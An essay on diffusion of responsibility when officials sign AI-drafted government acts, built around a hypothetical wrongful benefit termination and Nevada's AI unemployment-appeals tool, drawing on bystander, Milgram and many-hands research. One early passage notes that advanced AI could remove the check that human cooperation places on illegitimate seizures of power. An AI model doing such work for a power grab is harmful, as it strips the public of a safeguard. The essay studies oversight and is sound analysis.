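# Diffusion of responsibility when officials approve AI-prepared government actions

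## Approval, responsibility and refusal

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible when others could also act or take the blame. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders to emergencies. It is now relevant to government too, because agencies have begun to use AI systems to prepare official acts (benefit rulings, grant decisions, regulations, legal memos, lists of military targets) that a human official then approves. Officials have sometimes refused to carry out orders they thought unlawful or wrong, partly because they felt the act would be their own. It is an open question whether officials still feel this way when they only approve work an AI system has prepared.

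An approver is the official whose consent or signature puts a prepared action into effect. An AI-prepared action is a government act whose text, reasons or list of targets came mainly from an AI system before an official approved it.

### The benefit order

In a hypothetical case, Hollis works at a benefits agency and must decide whether to sign an order ending Pruitt's monthly disability benefit. An AI system read his bank records and medical letters, found that his March income was over the limit, matched that finding to the regulation and wrote a two-page order with reasons. The order has no effect until Hollis signs it, and she has about forty other files that day. The order is wrong because the March "income" was a back payment that the agency owed Pruitt, which the regulation does not count. The bank record that proves this is on page 31 of the file. If Hollis signs, Pruitt's benefit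 stops at the end of the month, though he can appeal.

Nevada has come close to this arrangement. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, which AP (2026) also carried in March, describes a Google-run tool that reads everything from the hearing, checks state law and writes the ruling, which the referee must sign off on. Officials said the tool takes five minutes to do work that takes a person between ten minutes and several hours. The referee's review adds ten to thirty minutes. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said it had fixed these problems. The contract required state workers to judge 90% of the rulings correct,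 though the state wanted to do somewhat better. If the tool only just met the contract, referees would receive a wrong ruling in about one case in ten. A later opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, reported that the agency had rolled out the tool and that claimants could not opt out.

*Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's own award application, describes the tool's output more modestly, as summaries and recommendations. It states that referees keep "full authority and accountability for the final decision". This makes referees formally responsible for their rulings, but the application offers no evidence on how responsible they feel for a ruling that someone else's software wrote.

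### Why refusal matters

An official who refuses to go along can help stop a coup, as well as a much smaller wrong such as one wrongly ended benefit. People who tried to seize or entrench power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI model Claude should behave, calls that need a "natural check" and warns that advanced AI could remove it by doing those people's work.

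*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, published by Lawfare, lists the reasons human subordinates resist a US president. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. According to the paper, AI systems in government would by default face none of these incentives.

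They worry mostly about AI replacing officials. Hollis still has her job and, in principle, all of those reasons to resist, but her part in making the order has changed. If ending a benefit used to take an investigator, a drafter and a lawyer, three people could have refused before the file reached her. Now she may be the only one who can, so more depends on what she thinks as she decides.

Refusal is not always good, because officials can also obstruct the lawful policy of an elected government. The Lawfare scholars grant that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check. That dispute does not affect Pruitt's order, because the order is wrong under the agency's own rules.

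### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* uses the story to show the word's different meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his role. He was also responsible for the loss in the sense that he caused it, though he blamed the winter storms, which can be responsible in this sense too. Doctors thought him sane enough to be responsible for his actions, and the courts held him liable.

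Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to assign in Hollis's case. Her signature would be a cause of Pruitt's loss, and so would the system's misreading of the back payment. Legal responsibility determines who must pay, compensate or explain, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a company that must answer for a defect it did everything possible to prevent.

Moral responsibility concerns whether Hollis deserves blame. On Johnson's account, people typically deserve blame when they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a similar list (a causal connection, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose) and adds that computing can complicate every item. For Hollis, the difficult condition is knowledge.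 She did not know about page 31, but she could have looked. How far her ignorance excuses her depends on whether forty files a day left her time to look.

Felt responsibility is the extent to which Hollis regards Pruitt's loss as her own doing and hers to answer for. It can differ from the other kinds of responsibility. She might be liable for the order yet feel that she only handled the paperwork, or feel guilty for years over an error that nobody could have caught. The question about AI preparation concerns felt responsibility, because a court's later finding can stop her from signing only if she anticipates it.

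Expecting to be held to account is a belief about what other people will do, and it differs from feeling responsible. Schillemans, Overman, Fawcett and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding felt accountability*, studied the heads of public agencies and used "felt accountability" for a manager's expectation of having to explain decisions to a parent department that the manager considers legitimate and expert enough to judge them. Overman and Schillemans (2022), in *Toward a Public Administration Theory of Felt Accountability*, argue that accountability mechanisms work properly only when people believe that someone will hold them to account. Hollis could refuse to sign only because she expects an audit, without feeling that Pruitt's loss would be her doing, or she could feel entirely responsible for the loss while being sure that nobody will ever ask about it.

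### The seizure experiment

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) provides the classic evidence on diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané ran the study in response to a newspaper report, since found to be wrong, that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. They recruited 72 New York University students, 59 women and 13 men, put each alone in a room, and told them to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone was live at a time, so no student could find out what anyone else was doing.

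One of the voices mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, until the intercom cut him off after about two minutes. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it, and gave up after six minutes. What they varied was how many other people the student believed were listening. The main comparison was among the women:

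| Other listeners, besides the victim | Students | Reported before the cut-off | Time to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could also hear it.

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present: the responsibility to help is shared, any blame for not helping is shared, and someone else may already be on the way to help. Only the first reason concerns how responsible a person feels. A student in their experiment who assumed that help was coming could have felt fully responsible and still not helped.

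The experiment cannot separate these reasons because it measured how quickly students acted. When the experimenters asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected them, and answers on a checklist of thoughts did not differ between the conditions. The students may have lacked insight into their own behaviour, but the drop in felt responsibility that gave the phenomenon its name is an inference from how they acted.

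Later researchers asked about responsibility directly. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), a Spanish study, gave participants a written scenario of abuse. The 806 participants told that they were the only witness rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.45 on average, and the 752 told that others were present rated it at 5.14. The difference was statistically significant but explained only about 1% of the variation in the ratings, and stated willingness to call the police or help the victim did not differ significantly between the groups. In a similar study of street harassment, *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026), participants were less willing to give two of four kinds of help when others were present. Answers to a written scenario are weak evidence of how people would act, but they suggest that felt responsibility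 can fall slightly without much change in what people intend to do.

If each of *n* bystanders independently has a probability *P* of helping by a given time, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages from the table, his chance of help before the cut-off is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra bystanders mainly delayed help. At 45 seconds, he had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance from a group of five.

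Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes a study of real street conflicts by Lindegaard and her team, in which bystanders intervened in almost every case, and more often when there were more of them. This is compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because a larger crowd can be more likely to include someone who helps even though each person in it is less likely to help. The same could be true of a chain of officials, any of whom can stop an order, but only if their lapses are independent, which they probably aren't if the officials all read the same AI-written summary of Pruitt's finances.

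Hollis differs from those students in ways that should make her feel more responsible. Approving orders is her job and her name goes on this one, whereas the students had no assigned duty and would have stayed anonymous. Pruitt also keeps his benefit if she does nothing, while a student who did nothing left the victim without help.

Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to intervene when they have accepted a duty beforehand. *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach and of a suitcase in self-service cafeterias. People who had agreed to watch the belongings were more likely to stop the thief, and on the beach they were also more likely to notice the theft. However, they had made their promise to a person they had just met, whereas Hollis has probably never met Pruitt, and her duty is to an agency that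 wants the queue cleared.

### From a prepared file to a refusal

Latané and Darley later broke helping down into a sequence of steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises. A bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that it is their responsibility to act, and two more steps follow before any help arrives. A comparable sequence for Hollis has four steps. She must notice that something is wrong with the order, see the order as her own act, decide that it is her responsibility to refuse it, and then refuse whatever the consequences. The second step has no counterpart in the experiment, since no student caused the seizure.

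AI preparation could affect each step differently. At the noticing step, an official who worked out Pruitt's income herself would have had the bank record open, while Hollis starts from a summary that already counts the back payment as income. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that reviewers could place too much trust in the AI's decision, a tendency known as automation bias. On the other hand, a draft that sets the finding beside its source could make the mistake easier to spot, and officials could spend the hours it saves on checking.

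If she does spot it, she may still think of the order as the system's work, or the agency's, because she never had to explain in her own words why Pruitt should lose his money. But the order may instead feel more like her own act than it would have before, because the investigator and the drafter are gone and hers is the only human name on it.

An official who sees the act as her own can still believe that stopping it is somebody else's job. She may reason that the legal office tested the system, the vendor maintains it, and a referee will hear any appeal. Automation adds some of these people but removes the colleagues who used to handle the file, so its net effect on this step is hard to predict.

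Hollis can sign the draft in seconds, but to reject it she has to write a new order or send the file back with reasons. The faster the system works, the more a refusal stands out. If an unlawful order comes from high up, she may lose her job for refusing, however strongly she feels responsible for the act.

A signature on a bad order therefore does not show which step failed. Reviewers who miss planted errors in an experiment have failed to notice them, but they may have felt entirely responsible for what they signed. When officials say in a survey that they feel responsible, their answers do not show whether they would refuse anything. And a refusal might come from fear of an audit rather than a sense of responsibility.

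Writers on the subject hold four main views of how approval affects responsibility. The first is that the machine acts as a moral buffer, putting psychological distance between Hollis and the harm so that she feels less ownership of the order. The second is that so many people contribute to an AI-prepared action, from the developers to the lawyers who cleared the system, that none of them feels responsible enough to stop it. The third is that responsibility concentrates on Hollis, whom the agency keeps in the process to take the blame for a system she barely controls. The fourth is that the superiors who chose the system and its settings can pass off their own decision as a technical result that Hollis approved. These views are compatible, since Hollis could feel very little about Pruitt's order, take all the blame for it, and thereby shield the director who had the system built.

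## The view that machine preparation distances the approver from the act

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, set out the idea of a moral buffer in two papers, although she was mainly thinking of people who launch missiles.

### Cummings's moral buffer

*Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) deals with weapons that need a person only when their goal has to change. Cummings wrote that people are even further from the decisions when such weapons operate in a swarm. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings extended the argument to any interface through which someone can do harm, including medical ones. Such an interface can become a moral buffer, which lets people "morally and ethically distance themselves from their actions". The buffer can be an object, such as a screen, or a process, such as an automated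 recommendation. Cummings distinguished it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people switch off self-censure to behave badly, but a buffer makes disengagement easier by making it less clear whose act it is.

Cummings's main example is a missile that an operator can redirect in flight within minutes, from more than 1,000 miles away. Older missiles could not be redirected after launch and took months to plan for, which gave commanders time to deliberate. She worried that commanders would skip that deliberation if they could say they were only following the automation's recommendation. She also criticised military mission-planning software that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, because the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

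Two accidents in the 2006 paper fit her argument less well. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them. It was climbing, but their display didn't show its rate of climb or descent. During the Iraq war, Patriot missile crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and the system shot down a British and an American aircraft. Both accidents involved confusing displays, so they are better evidence about whether operators notice errors than about how responsible they feel.

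Cummings thought the buffering effect would grow when people saw the computer as a legitimate authority. Her example was APACHE, a system hospitals used to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to use it only for consultation. But she argued that if its recommendations kept proving accurate, overworked staff might start following them by default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off life support. People also tend to treat complex automation as if it had a will of its own, as when airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "What is it doing?"

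Cummings argued by analogy and did not measure how responsible any of these users felt. She drew partly on the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from long range but quite often refuse to kill hand to hand. Her experimental evidence on distance came from Stanley Milgram.

### What Milgram found about distance

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give the learner a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he went silent. If the teacher hesitated, the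 experimenter worked through four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Psychology students who had read a description of the set-up expected about 1% to do so. The teachers mostly believed the shocks were real, and they rated the pain of the last ones 13.4 on average on a 14-point scale. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously. The men who obeyed had generally noticed that they were hurting someone, so their failure to stop came at a later step.

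Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* describes what happened when he brought the learner closer, using 40 people in each condition. The percentages below come from Macmillan's textbook table, *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, and from Miller (2014) for the condition with physical contact.

| Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts | Refused earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
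| Next room, pounding on the wall | 65% | 35% |
| Next room, protesting aloud | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Same room | 40% | 60% |
| Same room, with the teacher forcing his hand onto a shock plate | 30% | 70% |

When the teacher was in the same room as the learner and could see him, 60% refused, which agrees with the 40% obedience rate in Scientific American. The 70% that Cummings gave is for teachers who had to hold the learner's hand down. Her general point still holds, but hearing the learner's protests made almost no difference. In pilot studies where the learner did not protest, almost everyone continued to the highest shock. Those teachers were perhaps the most like Hollis, who hears nothing from Pruitt, though they also had less reason to think they were doing harm.

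*Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, from SWPS University, describes a newer test of distance by two of the university's psychologists, Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb. They randomly assigned 160 people to four conditions and, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts. They found that people obeyed less when the learner was in the room with them and more when the experimenter was.

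Distance seems to affect obedience, but perhaps not by changing how responsible people feel. Milgram offered six explanations. When the learner is close, the teacher may feel more empathy, find it harder to put him out of mind, dislike being watched by him, or gain an ally against the experimenter. People may also have learned to restrain themselves only with those nearby. The sixth explanation, which is the closest to felt responsibility, is that teachers find it harder to experience the switch and the scream as parts of one act when they happen in different rooms.

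### Did the teachers see themselves as instruments?

Milgram theorized that people in a hierarchy can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. They keep their moral sense but apply it to how well they do the job. They feel responsible *to* the authority, but not *for* what it tells them to do. In this state, Hollis would take pride in clearing the queue and feel little about Pruitt.

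Milgram summarised his account of refusal in a formula. A person obeys when *B* > *s* − *r* and disobeys when *B* < *s* − *r*, where *B* is whatever binds the person to the authority, such as politeness or a promise to help, *s* is the strain of doing something that feels wrong, and *r* is whatever relieves that strain. A buffer lowers *s*. Milgram used the word "buffer" himself, and counted the shock generator as one because pressing a switch is much easier than hitting a man. The formula is more a way of organising the theory than something anyone could calculate. One of his measurements also fits it poorly, since the obedient teachers reported slightly more tension at the worst moment than those who refused. They had also given stronger shocks, which may explain the difference.

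Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from individual sessions. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a woman who stopped at 210 volts because, she said, she didn't want to be responsible for anything happening to the learner. A man he calls Fred Prozi asked who would take responsibility, and continued to 450 volts after the experimenter said that he would. But Prozi's question suggests that he felt responsible until the experimenter accepted responsibility. A drafting system can't relieve Hollis of responsibility in that way, though a manager who told her that the legal office took responsibility for every draft perhaps could.

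Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject the view that Milgram's participants were passive instruments. They note that across all of his variants, most people did not go to 450 volts. Participants, acting as teachers, tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said they had no choice. If they had seen themselves as his instruments, the direct order should have worked best. Haslam and Reicher conclude that the obedient teachers were engaged followers who believed in the science and identified with the man running the experiment. In a milder experiment, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, asked people to choose negative adjectives for increasingly pleasant groups. People were more likely to continue when a prompt appealed to scientific goals, and less likely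 when it resembled an order.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They argue that a polite request from a professor can work as an order, and that the last prompt may have failed because it contradicted an assurance that people could leave at any time. However, the procedure in Milgram's 1963 paper includes only an assurance that participants could keep their payment whatever happened. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite experts who judged that teachers in one of the most obedient conditions would have identified more with the learner than with the experimenter, the opposite of what engaged followership requires. Hollander and Turowetz (2018), who studied Milgram's archived recordings, also dispute engaged followership.

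Hollis considers the teachers' own division of blame the most useful evidence. Afterwards, Milgram asked them to split responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. This suggests at most a partial loss of felt responsibility. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the obedient teachers may have blamed themselves only once it was over. They may be right, but then Milgram's theory lacks direct evidence about what people felt while pressing the switches.

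### Which of this applies to a drafted order?

The idea of a moral buffer combines physical distance from the victim, deference to the machine as an authority, and loss of authorship, meaning the feeling that someone or something else composed the act. Any of these can be present without the others.

The evidence is strongest for physical distance, but AI preparation may add little of it. Long before AI, officials were ending the benefits of people they had never met, and Nevada's referees still hold a hearing before the tool writes the ruling. A summary could increase the distance if it reduced Pruitt's medical letters to a single line. But Milgram's results for voices heard through a wall suggest that the full letters might not have moved Hollis much either. The timing of protest may matter more. All 14 men who refused in the 1963 experiment did so after the learner had started pounding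 on the wall. Pruitt may not know he has anything to protest until Hollis has signed, and his appeal will then go to someone else.

Deference is harder to carry over from Milgram's laboratory, because the agentic state requires a person of higher status. Milgram reports that when an ordinary man told participants to shock the experimenter, all of them stopped at the experimenter's first protest. The drafting system does not outrank Hollis, and Cummings calls the users of weapon interfaces "decision makers with authority", not subordinates. Hollis may well defer to a director who wants the queue cleared, but the director would want that without AI too. If she defers to the system, she probably does so as she would to a good accountant, because she thinks it is usually right. That trust could stop her from checking page 31, but it would not by itself make her feel less responsible for an order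 she believes is correct.

Loss of authorship fits Hollis's situation best, but there is little evidence for it. When Milgram let teachers choose the shock level, they averaged less than 60 volts and only two of 40 went above 150. However, nobody was ordering them to go higher, so the result mostly shows the effect of orders. People went along even more readily when someone else pressed the switch, but nobody else signs Hollis's order. Hollis is also more like the experimenter than the teachers, because she decides whether something a machine has written will take effect, rather than carrying out another person's decision.

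The new experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski comes a little closer to her case. Half of their 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, and the other half only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go up to 150 volts, compared with four of the other 40. That difference was not statistically significant, but those who had taught him also needed more prompting to continue, and that difference was significant. Grzyb and Dolinski think that teaching made people feel partly responsible for the learner's mistakes. They did not ask participants about this, and teaching may also have created a bond. An official who had gone through Pruitt's bank records herself and phoned him about the March payment might hesitate for either reason.

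Some people expect machines to have the opposite effect. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer writing about autonomous weapons, argues that operators may become "enmeshed" with a machine and feel morally responsible for what it does. He compares them to a commander who feels the moral weight of what his marines do even though he cannot control each of them. Like Cummings, he offers theory and no measurements. But Hollis's job is closer to the commander's than to pressing switches on instruction, because a commander authorises what others then do.

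### What the view predicts about refusal

If AI preparation acts as a moral buffer, officials should refuse less often even when they notice the error. Hollis would find the back payment on page 31, realise the order was wrong, and still be more likely to sign it than if she had drafted it herself. An experimenter could test this by telling every official about the error and varying only who had written the draft.

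The remedy depends on which part of the buffer affects Hollis. If distance is the problem, she should refuse more often when she phones Pruitt before signing. If it is authorship, she should refuse more often when she has to write the reasons herself, even if she never speaks to him. If she treats the system as an authority, showing her how often its orders are wrong might help, though this would also make her check more carefully.

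On Haslam and Reicher's account, Hollis might sign a bad order because she believes in the agency's work, such as stopping overpayments, and sees her signature as contributing to it. She would then feel responsible for the order and perhaps proud of it. A low refusal rate would not show whether she felt this way or had stopped feeling that the order was hers, but making her feel more responsible would help only in the second case.

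## The view that too many people share in the decision

Hollis may feel less responsible for Pruitt's loss because many other people helped to produce the order, even if working from a draft doesn't make the loss feel distant. Political theorists studied this problem long before AI drafting, but they wrote mostly about whom to blame and less about what officials feel.

### Thompson's problem of many hands

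When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and he thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

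Suppose the director of Hollis's agency takes full responsibility for Pruitt's order. The director has probably never heard of Pruitt, so punishment for that one order would be unfair, but it is also unlikely. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the agency would mean that either everyone in it is equally to blame or everyone is excused, so a clerk who warned about the tool would be treated the same as the manager who ignored him. Thompson doesn't object to fining an organisation, as long as individuals are also held responsible.

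One of Thompson's examples is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commission wrote in its report that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Thompson complains that nobody could tell from such sentences which offices to redesign.

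Thompson (2017) would hold officials personally responsible for what they do or fail to do, using the ordinary moral criteria of causation, knowledge and freedom to choose. In *Designing Responsibility*, he uses these criteria to reject several common excuses.

Hollis might say that if she hadn't signed, a colleague would have. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for her, it also works for the colleague, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. She might say that she didn't know about page 31, but ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be responsible without having foreseen this particular mistake if she should have known such mistakes were likely. If she says that forty files a day left her no choice, Thompson would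 ask what alternatives she realistically had, since pressure can reduce her responsibility without removing it.

Responsibility of this kind is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. Thompson (2004) holds in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault corresponding to shares of compensation. So a vendor's carelessness would not reduce Hollis's own, though she may still feel that it does. Thompson thinks people are less likely to see their own part in a harm when many people contribute to it, but he offers no measurements.

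He admits his approach has a limit. If the tool miscounted back payments for thousands of people, each approver would have signed only some of the orders, and the blame that all the individuals deserved might add up to less than the harm. His remedy is to appoint named overseers responsible for finding and correcting faults in how the organisation works. If they fail, people will know whom to blame next time. He notes that this involves more people in the process, though with more precise duties.

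### What computing adds

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes four levels at which she had found "many hands" contributing to a computer system. No single person at a software company makes every decision about a product. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, often using code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and the hardware may be at fault too.

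AI adds more people to the decision. One group defines the task and selects the data, another trains the model, and another monitors it in use. Those training the model may also start from a general model that many people at a different company built. If the developer never specified what the model was for, it is hard to say whether the developer or whoever deployed it is at fault for a failure in a benefits office. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

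Nissenbaum also worried that programmers would dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs". That excuse is more plausible for AI, because even a well-trained model makes some mistakes. If a contract requires 90% of rulings to be correct, as Nevada's did, both the vendor and the person who signed a wrong ruling can describe it as one of the expected 10%.

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, went further and argued that for some machines nobody is responsible. On his view, it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. A manufacturer normally transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a lift that had adapted itself to a building's traffic, left an executive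 waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and made him miss a meeting. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, because it could not have predicted or prevented this.

He considered human approval as a solution and mostly dismissed it. One of his examples was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. He thought people could not supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack, and that in other cases supervision would cost too much.

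Hollis is better placed than the operators Matthias had in mind because she has the bank record and can refuse to sign, but his point about cost still applies to her. She has twelve minutes for each of forty files in an eight-hour day, and an agency that gave her an hour for each would lose much of what it hoped to save. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution and that there was now "a much wider, more general responsibility crisis".

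### The people behind Pruitt's order

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, list developers, data generators, procurers, deployers, users and overseers among the people behind an AI system. In Hollis's hypothetical case, seven contributors might have looked like this:

| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have changed |
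| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of the general model | It sometimes misreads documents | Its error rate, and the advice on suitable uses |
| Vendor of the benefits tool | How often the tool failed in tests | Whether the tests included back payments |
| Official who bought the tool | The accuracy that the contract required | The standard for orders that end a benefit |
| Agency lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions | The regulation does not count back payments | The instructions, by adding a sentence about back payments |
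| Payments office, which owns the data | It sent Pruitt a back payment in March | The label on that payment |
| Hollis, the approver | What the draft said, but not what was on page 31 | Whether this order took effect |
| Director | Approvers had forty files a day | The workload, or whether anyone rechecked a sample |

The payments office knew that the money was a back payment, and the lawyer knew that back payments don't count. Together they knew enough to see that the order was wrong, but neither saw it. Hollis could stop this particular mistake, while most of the others involved could only make such mistakes less common.

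Under Thompson's criterion, several of them were probably causes of Pruitt's loss. Pruitt would have kept his benefit if the lawyer had added the sentence, or perhaps if the payments office had labelled the money. But Thompson distinguishes between being one of many causes and being a cause worth singling out, and the second can depend on whether the person neglected a duty. The developer may have done nothing wrong, while the lawyer's omission looks more like a lapse, especially if back payments are common.

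### A two-signature order

An agency worried about errors might require a second signature. Naumov and Tao (2025) provide a way to analyse such procedures in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They call someone *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if it can end with at least two people responsible in this sense.

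They draw a procedure as a tree, in which one person chooses at each branching point and each end point is an outcome. Let *win*(*a*, *S*) be the set of points from which person *a* can guarantee an outcome in the set *S*. It contains the end points in *S*, and working backwards from them gives the rest. A point where *a* chooses is in *win*(*a*, *S*) if at least one of the next points is, and a point where someone else chooses is in it only if all of the next points are. Person *a* is responsible for an outcome *Y* if the path to *Y* passes through any point in *win*(*a*, not *Y*).

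Suppose Hollis decides first, her supervisor decides second, and Pruitt loses his benefit only if both sign. The supervisor can keep the benefit in place by refusing, so the supervisor's point belongs to *win*(supervisor, kept). Hollis can also keep it in place by refusing, whatever the supervisor would have done, so the starting point belongs to *win*(Hollis, kept). If both sign, the path passes through both points and both people are responsible. Naumov and Tao give the example of a law in colonial America that needed approval from both an assembly and the English king.

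They prove that when two people decide, the only way to avoid diffusion is to make one of them a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any possible outcome regardless of what the other does. With more people, any procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", in which, whatever people do, the process reaches a point where one person can choose alone among all the outcomes. The proofs assume that people act in turn and know what everyone before them did. A majority vote by paper ballot doesn't meet these assumptions, and can avoid both diffusion and dictatorship. But if an agency lets two officials veto Pruitt's order, one after the other, it cannot also have only one person responsible for it.

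Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, also analyse the opposite problem, in which something bad happens and nobody is counterfactually responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses first and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible in this sense. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. The governor could not have overruled the board.

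Hollis's agency would create the same gap if it passed every order she rejected to a colleague who could sign it instead. If she signed, she could say that refusing would not have guaranteed Pruitt his benefit, and the colleague would never have been asked to decide. Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it, but this definition makes that excuse a complete defence. That seems a good reason not to use the definition as a full account of blame, though it may still explain why refusing would feel pointless to Hollis.

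The analysis also depends on whether the AI system counts as an agent. If Hollis can end a benefit only when the system has drafted an order, then either could have prevented Pruitt's loss, and the case has the same structure as the two-signature order. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers, so Hollis would share it with them. But if she could have ended the benefit without a draft, the system could not have guaranteed that Pruitt kept it, and she alone would be responsible.

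None of this shows that anyone feels less responsible. When Hollis and her supervisor both sign, the definition makes each of them fully responsible. The definition also doesn't depend on what they know about the file, so the supervisor would be responsible even if Hollis had removed page 31. Naumov and Tao consider diffusion generally undesirable because it might lead people to leave action to others or to blame each other. But a second signature also gives Pruitt another chance that someone will stop the order. Experiments on groups and chains of decision-makers can help to show whether that chance outweighs any loss of care.

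### Are responsibility gaps a choice?

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied to Matthias that whether a responsibility gap arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity". People would have to decide to use a machine that nobody could control and also accept that nobody would answer for it. They could use the machine and still hold someone responsible. Strict liability already holds companies responsible for some outcomes they could not control, and the public expects engineers to answer for what they build. Johnson accepts that a gap might still appear, but only as a result of negotiation between people.

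In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler makes a similar argument about military commanders, and blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. A US Navy captain loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time, because her job includes building a crew that can act responsibly without her. By the same reasoning, a commander who delegates a task to a machine remains responsible for it.

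These replies show that an institution can always find someone to hold responsible for what a machine does. They answer Matthias's worry about fairness less convincingly, since strict liability makes people pay whether or not they deserve blame. They also barely address whether the people involved feel responsible. A rule that made the vendor compensate Pruitt would close the legal gap, but it might even make Hollis feel less involved.

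Schmitz and Bryson come closer to her situation because they write about bureaucracies. They call an arrangement that lets responsibility dissipate an "ethics sink", and argue that it results from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution around it. One can form when people treat an AI system as a moral agent. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should carry responsibility, because penalties deter officials, while developers or operators can delete or rewrite whatever makes an AI system respond to a penalty.

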